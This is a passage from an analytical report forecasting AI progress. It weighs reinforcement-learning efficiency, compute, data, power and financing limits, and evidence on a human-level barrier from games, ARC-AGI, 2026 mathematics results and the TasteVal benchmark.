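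The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a possible reason, which is that reinforcement learning provides far less information per token than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. A token chosen from 100,000 options can provide at most about 16 bits of information. A strong model already predicts most tokens well, so the average is nearer one bit at GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, but 10,000 tokens still provide about 11,000 bits, some of them noise. In reinforcement learning, a model might write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single grade, right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. That bit can still be very useful because it concerns whether the model succeeded at something people want done, whereas most of the 11,000 bits concern other people's choice of words.

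Ord argues that reinforcement learning worked so well, despite being so inefficient, because it started from a very low base. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold brings the total from 101 to 110, which a company would barely notice. Increasing it a hundredfold brings the total to 200, and another hundredfold increase brings it to 10,100. On Ord's slope, both hundredfold increases add about the same number of points to the score, but the first doubles the total compute and the second multiplies it by 50. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget does.

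Companies have probably reached that stage, since Genewein and colleagues say that training after pretraining now uses at least as much compute as pretraining. If Ord is right and nothing else has changed, a slowdown should be under way.

### What happened in 2026

The overall record shows no slowdown. METR's time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November, and the scores of Anthropic's best internal models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November.

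The timing of earlier accelerations suggests that reinforcement learning gives a company a lasting increase in its rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the main acceleration to April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after that. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke this down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once and has improved at a roughly steady rate since. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both jumps and that Anthropic adopted it later.

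If so, OpenAI has made steady progress for two years since its jump, which is longer than a brief burst from a low base would be expected to last. But in the second of those years, its pretraining also began to improve much faster. Ability still rose at about the same rate as before, so the other main source of progress may have weakened. That would be the slowdown Ord predicted, hidden by the faster improvement in pretraining. Alternatively, the loss figures may exaggerate that improvement, or OpenAI may need more time to get the best out of its new pretrained models.

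Open-weight models allow a cleaner test, because outsiders can measure their loss directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with the same pretraining loss and found that newer ones still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, but the result does show that training after pretraining was still improving models as of November 2026.

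Ord's slopes are also limited as a forecast because they come from one mathematics test and OpenAI's early reasoning models. The slope for o1 reflects how OpenAI did reinforcement learning in 2024, and developers have since changed the tasks, the grading and the pretrained models they start from.

### Longer thinking, higher bills

Ord expects most future gains from this kind of training to come from models that think for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. A company pays for training once, but somebody pays for inference compute every time the model is used. An answer that costs 10 cents would cost $10 if the model did a hundred times as much thinking. Few people would pay that for a recipe, though it would be a small price for a proof that mathematicians have wanted for decades.

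Even so, having a model think for longer is usually cheaper than giving it more reinforcement learning. On Ord's figures, the same gain takes either 100 times the inference or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. Longer thinking therefore costs less unless a company already spends about 100 times as much or more on running the model as it spent on its reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues estimate that costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, after about three years and four months, an answer that uses 100 times as much thinking would cost the same as the original answer did at the start.

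This may widen the gap between what AI can do at any price and what it does in ordinary use. A laboratory could announce a remarkable result that cost millions of dollars in computation, while the AI most people can afford improves more slowly.

### Falling returns and no returns

Under a power law, each extra unit of compute helps less than the last, but it always helps somewhat. The irreducible loss E limits how well a model can predict text, but o3 shows that ability can improve a lot while loss stays the same.

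Readers cannot distinguish the two from a chart of loss against time. OpenAI's curve was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025, but by SemiAnalysis' account the company had problems with pretraining in that period and kept reusing one pretrained model, so for much of it there was no better model to measure. The curve would also have been flat if the method had stopped working. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If loss stopped falling as compute increased, while still well above any plausible value of E, that would be evidence of a wall. Neither company has published that chart.

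Under the 2020 formula, diminishing returns lead to a stall only if effective compute stops growing. Even if it only doubled each year, loss would still fall by about 3% a year.

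## Will AI run short of data, chips, power or money?

Effective compute will probably grow more slowly by the end of the decade, and money is the most likely reason. A complete stop is much less likely, because chips and algorithms would keep improving even if companies spent no more on computing each year than they do now.

### The arithmetic of effective compute

Genewein and colleagues arrive at tenfold growth a year by multiplying three trends from the past decade. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms get the same performance out of a third of the compute:

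1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. If spending stopped growing, its growth factor would fall from 2.5 to 1, and effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 a year. A thousandfold increase would then take about four years and seven months, compared with two years and ten months on the present trend, so growth would continue at a little over 60% of its current speed.

The 3 is uncertain, and other estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite go up to 6. The 3 may also depend on the 2.5, because the experiments behind better algorithms use compute. A freeze on spending could therefore slow progress more than this calculation suggests.

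### Running out of text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion usable tokens, allowing for training on some of it more than once. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. LeCun says a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of that stock. A fourfold increase in training compute is enough to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, training sets that double each year would grow from a tenth of the stock to all of it in a little over three years.

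Models can write more training text themselves, but training on it can make later models worse. A model reproduces common patterns in its training data more reliably than rare ones, so if each generation of models learns only from the output of the one before, unusual facts and phrasings disappear first and mistakes build up. Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The danger is greatest when model output replaces human text, and much smaller when developers discard the bad output and add the rest to the human text they already have.

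Bad generated data is easiest to filter out in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can produce a huge number of worked problems, and the developer keeps only those that pass the check. Developers also build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model earns points for doing a task well. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and by some guesses, generating data uses around 20% of their compute.

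Both substitutes need people who know the subject. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that expertise is the bottleneck. One of his projects trains models to resist instructions that attackers hide in the text the models read, and few people are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, points to skills that nobody has written down, such as running a chip factory. He thinks that even if every employee wore a camera and narrated the job, gathering the recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. A model also can't simulate such work for itself without first understanding it.

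Better data can partly make up for a shortage of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of seven years' public datasets and seven years' public training methods. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, about two million times less than GPT-4, so the split may differ for leading models. If it holds, much of what people call algorithmic progress is careful selection and cleaning of text. That makes the fixed stock of text less worrying, but trouble with data would also lower the factor of 3.

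If Anyone Builds It's *But won’t we run out of data*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a data shortage would last only until someone invents methods that need less data, which must exist because people become intelligent on far less data than any AI. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling, but it doesn't show how long the invention would take, and a ten-year wait would be a stall. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December are more reassuring about the near future. They show pretraining improving faster in 2026 than before, even though Villalobos and colleagues thought text might run out as early as that year.

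### Chips and power

The computers that train leading models have quickly become more powerful. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips that could together perform 7 × 10^18 operations a second. The clusters of 2024 reached about 10^20, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 10^21 in 2026, which would be growth of about 3.5-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) compared a similar rate, fourfold a year, with the spread of mobile phones, which grew twofold a year at its peak, and with solar capacity, which grew 1.5-fold a year.

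Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four possible limits on this growth: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and a "latency wall", the minimum time a training run must take because of unavoidable delays. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. Electricity would be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second.

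Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends in investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue to 2030. It listed a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than either analysis because it treats a plateau before 2030 as plausible.

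Companies have not been making their training runs as large as they could, so the limit on what is feasible in 2030 may matter less than it seems. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4 would have produced runs of about 5 × 10^27 operations by 2026, but Anthropic trained most of its models that year with less than a fiftieth of that each. Much of the compute goes to experiments and to serving customers instead. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A shortage may therefore first force companies to choose between serving customers and doing research.

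The supply of AI computing power is already growing more slowly than it did. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, total capacity will eventually grow at 2.5 times a year too.

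The leading developers have so far escaped this limit by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will have about four times as much computing capacity at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. Their share can't keep growing at this rate for long. Suppose the leading developers together use a quarter of the world's AI compute. If their use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, they will need all of it within three years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

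Electricity sets a harder limit than chips or data, but a later one. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At that rate, they would reach 500 gigawatts in 2035 and use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Yet the projected growth to 2030 is only 58% a year. The energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improves by 40% a year, according to the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Together these would let compute grow about 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the current growth in chip sales but well below the fourfold growth that leading developers are used to.

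Local opposition makes sites harder to find. According to Quartz, protests blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects over two years. That is small compared with the $800 billion a year that Horton says AI companies are putting into data centres, but resistance is growing. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Large sites also take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical for such a cluster and one to three years for a very large data centre. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was to take four or five years. Longer delays add financial risk because companies have to commit money earlier. When spending grows 2.5 times a year, a company that orders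 one year ahead has to commit 2.5 times its present budget, while one that orders three years ahead has to commit nearly 16 times its present budget, long before it knows whether customers will want the product.

### Who pays?

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's part was about $65 billion. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter, so its revenue more than covered its computing, though it has other costs. OpenAI's revenue was a little over $40 billion a year, less than the $50 billion that its president, Greg Brockman, testified it would spend on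 compute in 2026.

The gap is much wider for the whole industry. If the owners of data centres have to recover their costs within five years and keep investing $800 billion a year, they will eventually need $800 billion a year in income to break even, before paying for electricity or interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about an eighth of that. Companies such as Google and Meta also use data centres to run AI in their own products. The gap would close if OpenAI and Anthropic's income doubled every year for three more years, but investors are relying on that growth.

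Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The 2026 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, found that AI's economic effect does not yet show up in national statistics or in companies' returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," it wrote, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in benefits from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Companies don't receive that value as revenue, so it doesn't help them repay loans.

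The panel also thinks that scaling, which drove the main advances of the past five years, is running short of new high-quality data, and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It does not forecast a stall. It expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, which agrees with Kaplan's account of how Anthropic's models improved in 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) says the panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace holds. The panel had reason to be careful, because insiders had underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced that Wooldridge would ask why in his talk on the study.

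Opinions differ on whether lenders will keep financing the AI boom. In August, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argued from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among the boom's lenders. Both could be right, because the strain falls mainly on the smaller companies that build data centres and rent them out. The analyst Nick Patience noted in November that Anthropic had raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, while bonds from CoreWeave, one of those smaller companies, were yielding around 15%. A yield that high usually means that investors see a serious risk of default. Up to $45 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in compute commitments was with Nscale, a supplier that still had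 to find the financing.

In the same month, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower growth in new revenue at the leading developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. The new forecast implies a sharp slowdown from the past decade, when spending on AI chips grew by about 150% a year. To reach $923 billion in 2030, it would have to grow by only 23% a year if chips make up half of today's $800 billion, or by 47% a year if they make up a quarter.

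### What a bust would do

If lenders lost confidence, they would first demand higher interest or refuse to refinance old loans. The weakest suppliers would cancel unfinished sites. AI developers would lose capacity they had counted on and have to divide what remained between customers and research. Because serving customers brings in money right away, they would probably cut training and experiments most.

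The existing chips would keep working, though, and surviving companies could buy them cheaply from bankrupt ones. The table compares the world's stock of AI computing power in two invented cases, with the starting stock set to 1. In both, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year and no chips wear out. Spending keeps growing 2.5-fold each year in the first case, while in the second it suddenly halves and stays at that level.

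| Years later | Spending keeps growing | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.6 |

After three years of bust, the world would have about a fifteenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, but still nearly four times as much as when the bust began. A real bust could be worse, since chips do wear out and spending could fall further.

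If Anyone Builds It expects no repeat of the "AI winters" of the 1970s to 1990s, when funding dried up for years. Public funders paid for AI research then and got tired of waiting for results, whereas today's companies have paying customers. That revenue is a strong reason to think research would survive a bust, but a weaker reason to expect growth to continue, because so much of the construction depends on lenders, who could also lose patience.

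### How slower compute would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so

growth in horizon = g × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where g is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency, in turn, depends on the compute spent on experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whitfill and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency then settles down to grow at a fixed multiple, k, of the growth in compute for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the result is

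growth in horizon = g × (1 + k) × growth in compute

Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so two doublings a year count as twice the growth of one. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. The model predicts that horizon plotted against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, forms a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how the developers balanced size and data. The trend levelled off a little at the top, and they do not consider the test decisive.

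They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach the same horizon at an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the progress it requires would come after the slowdown begins.

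Those dates already look too late, because the forecast starts from a horizon that doubles every seven months, and in 2026 it doubled about every 3.6 months. The faster growth is also a problem for the rule, because horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate in OpenAI's figures up to 2025, but in 2026 horizons grew about tenfold a year while the leading developers' computing capacity grew about fourfold. Something other than the amount of compute must have helped, perhaps better reinforcement learning.

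The rule is still useful for estimating how much a freeze on spending could delay progress. With spending level, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, by 1.5 times a year instead of 3.75, which is 31% of the present logarithmic rate. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about once a year. If algorithms kept improving at their present rate, horizons would double about every six months. A freeze in November 2026, when the horizon was about 40 hours, would have delayed a horizon of 160 hours from mid-2027 to late 2028 in the first case, or late 2027 in the second.

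Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If AI researchers could make up for missing compute, the delay would be shorter.

### Which limit comes first?

The text shortage has probably begun already, and developers have been able to make up for it by spending money in subjects where they can check the answers. Money is likely to be the next limit, from about 2028. OpenAI expects growth in its own spending to slow then, and *Slowdown After 2028* projects that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower at some point between 2027 and 2029. Starting from 3.5 times a year, that would leave growth of about 1.4 times a year, which is roughly what better chips provide by themselves. Power would become the tighter limit only if funding continued, and probably not until the 2030s, though delays at particular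 sites will cause problems sooner.

None of this would stop progress, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving. If spending grew by 23% a year, the low estimate in SemiAnalysis' forecast, effective compute would grow about 5.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Gains that would take ten years on the present trend would take about 14, or about 22 if algorithmic progress slowed along with compute.

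## Is there a barrier near the human level?

More money and computing power would not help if AI ran into a barrier at about the human level. Physics and mathematics limit what any mind can do, but nothing in them puts the limit at that level. Critics argue more convincingly that today's models lack some ability that people have. The results of 2026 have weakened that argument in subjects where answers are quick to check, but it is still fairly strong elsewhere.

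### Hard problems and unpredictable futures

Some problems have too many possible answers for any computer to try them all. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from, and each extra city multiplies that number by 20 or more. If one computer can barely manage 20 cities by trying every route, a computer a million times faster can manage 24.

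Good answers are much easier to find than perfect ones. A program that starts with any route and keeps swapping pieces of it to shorten it usually gets within a few per cent of the shortest, which is close enough for a delivery company. Some of the limits may also be less strict than they seem. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve one well-known family of hard problems must grow exponentially in the worst case.

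The future is hard to predict for a different reason. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the measurements extends a useful forecast by only about a week. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because the missing information is about the state of the air.

These limits apply to human brains too. They would create a barrier near the human level only if people were already close to the best possible performance at almost everything. That would be a strange coincidence, since brains evolved to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull.

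People already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. No superintelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, or anybody at guessing lottery numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. That may be right about elections, but AI in general would stop near the human level only if people were also close to the best possible performance in research, engineering and programming. Those fields have a long record of people later finding much better answers.

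### What happened in chess and Go

Playing either game perfectly would require searching more positions than any computer could ever examine, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess. Strong programs search a tiny share of the possibilities and rely on learned judgment about which positions are promising.

That has been enough for chess programs to far surpass people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs kept improving. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, the highest any person has reached, while the best programs are rated at about 3600. Under the rating formula, a player rated d points lower can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, so Carlsen at his best would get fewer than two points from 100 games. The comparison is rough because the programs earn their ratings against each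 other. The best programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, which suggests that they are near a real ceiling, several hundred points above the best human.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. Nineteen months later, DeepMind announced a version that had learned only by playing against itself, and it beat the 2016 version 100 games to none. The rate of improvement did not visibly change at the human level.

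Superhuman AI players can still have gaps that people would find embarrassing. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a danger that the program did not detect. He had learned the trick from a second AI, which researchers had trained to look for weaknesses.

Games also suit AI unusually well. The rules never change, the result is always clear, and a program can play millions of games in a day. So although chess and Go show that the human level is not a barrier in general, they can't show how AI will do in fields with none of these advantages.

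### The abstraction barrier

One worry is that a model trained on human work can never get beyond human ideas. Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers behind the Google DeepMind paper, calls this limit the "abstraction barrier". People formed concepts such as force, gene and inflation by observing the world over thousands of years, whereas a language model gets them ready-made from text. It may become extremely good at recombining them but still be unable to form new ones. Lerchner also makes the stronger claim that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because discovering them requires an agent with experience to connect symbols to the physical world.

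Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but all the science in it predated Isaac Newton. The model would know nothing of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

They are probably right, but no single person could have done it either. More than two centuries separate Newton's laws from general relativity, and in that time thousands of people built new instruments, ran experiments and invented the mathematics that Einstein used, so the example holds AI to the standard of a whole civilisation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested the fairer test of giving an AI what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity.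 One person did manage that, and Hassabis said in 2025 that AI clearly could not.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help to locate the supposed barrier. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, as AlphaGo did with its 37th move in the second game against Lee. The move astonished the commentators, and Lee called it "creative and beautiful". Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two kinds.

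Evidence from chess counts against Lerchner's stronger claim. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess without seeing any human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, extracted some of the concepts it had formed and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions involving those concepts than they had before. So computation alone produced ideas that were new and useful to some of the best players in the world, though only in a narrow domain whose rules people had supplied.

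This result doesn't rule out the weaker claim that learning from human text confines a model to human concepts. But reinforcement learning now gives language models some feedback of the kind AlphaZero had, since a proof checker or software test can reward an approach that no person has written down.

New concepts about the physical world also have to be tested by experiment, and Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions and living things can't be sped up at will. Physics and biology might then advance at the speed of experiments instead of the speed of computers. This would slow progress in those subjects, though choosing better experiments could make up for part of the slowdown.

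### Could many human-level copies add up to a superintelligence?

Even if individual AIs stopped at the human level, developers could run many of them. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. A group of copies would also need fewer layers of management than a human organisation, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once.

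Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the population of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a million workers would become more than 15 billion in three years. Even if the population grew only 5.5-fold a year, the rate at which effective compute would grow under a sharp slowdown in spending, it would pass the world's human population in a little over five years.

How much these copies could achieve depends partly on how well the work divides. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another. Even a million copies working at human speed could finish it at most ten times as fast as one could. If each copy also thought ten times as fast, the project could go up to 100 times as fast, unless the sequential steps were experiments that take a fixed time.

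Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand judges each had a 60% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right almost every time. A thousand copies with identical opinions would be right 60% of the time, just like one copy. Developers could train copies into different specialists or give them different starting information, but how much similar models can gain from working together is an open question, according to Genewein and colleagues.

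The argument from copies therefore works well against a ceiling on individual intelligence, but less well if AI lacks an ability that people have. Human scientists together went beyond Newton because at least some of them could form new concepts. A billion systems that all lacked this ability might only recombine old concepts very quickly.

### What the critics say is missing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, in 2025, and 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, but they describe a similar consensus about today's methods. They expect developers to keep adding the missing parts, and think that some of these will fit into the present approach without radical changes.

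The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the missing ability was learning on the job. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can keep notes, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away when they make a mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, so he expected a delay of several years.

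In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from experience. He chose efficiency rather than skill alone because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough data. AI systems are often very inefficient by this standard. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar agents each played up to 200 years' worth of the computer game StarCraft II to reach professional level.

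The first ARC-AGI test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. AI systems did poorly on it for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using an enormous amount of computing per puzzle. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in March 2025, on which o3 scored about 3%. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, well above the average person's 60%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. People could finish all of the games, while the leading models at the time scored below 1%.

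Chollet can fairly say that people can still invent tests that are easy for humans and very hard for AI. If AI had a general ability to learn, such tests should be difficult to invent by now. But AI took five years to do well on the first version of his test and about one year on the second, so a very low score at release is a poor guide to the score a year later. Developers may have raised scores partly by training AI on similar puzzles, and Chollet warns that skill gained this way isn't evidence of a general ability to learn.

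LeCun thinks current AI systems lack a model of the physical world. Gary Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need explicit machinery for rules and symbols. Recent work in mathematics gives him some support. Language models there often work with Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, and the combination looks rather like the hybrid he recommended. But developers took only a few years to build it, so a critic can correctly identify what is missing and still be wrong that progress will stop.

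None of the four thinks human-level AI is impossible. LeCun and Chollet have started companies to build the systems they think are needed. If they are right, the present approach could plateau, stalling progress until one of these alternatives catches up.

Slow learning also matters less for AI than for a person. Every surgeon has to train separately, but a developer can train a model once, at great expense, and then copy it. This approach fails where little data exists, or where the job changes faster than developers can retrain the model. Both problems arise when a job depends on a firm's unwritten habits.

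### Mathematics in 2026

Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that language models can come up with important new ideas. As late as 2025, sceptics could ask why none had done so, despite having read most of the world's science. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

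The biggest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

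Solving one in eleven is significant because human experts had failed to settle any of these problems. The rate was much lower in a more controlled test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The rate may have been lower partly because Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and interest, and the systems had to write every proof in Lean. The October results also came from a model that OpenAI had not released. The test suggests that ordinary users could not yet get such results on demand, but solving two problems of this kind would be a good year's work for most mathematicians.

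Most of the AI results needed a general argument, though some could have come from brute search. Computers are good at searching for counterexamples, and a single one disproves a statement about all numbers. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that about a fifth were, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

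Mathematicians also admire some of the ideas in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions deeply creative. This is a clear case of Boden's combinational creativity. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things.

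These results leave little room for a barrier near the human level in mathematical reasoning. They are a weaker test of the abstraction barrier, because people had already recognized which questions were worth asking and invented the concepts needed to state them. They are an even weaker test of learning on the job, because a mathematical problem stays the same while the model works on it.

### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

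Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. If AI had a barrier near the human level, taste would be a likely place for it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of taste that concerns experiments. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. The model or expert described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model or expert used the result to choose the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single chip. Because everyone used the same coding agent, differences in programming skill had little effect.

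The best human attempts used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, had doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

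Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was luck, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the final submissions by how much they departed from published work. None contained a wholly new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. This is not good evidence for the abstraction barrier, because no human submission contained one either. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed a part substantially. A test that lasts a few days may be too short for invention, so it can't show whether people have an ability that the models lack.

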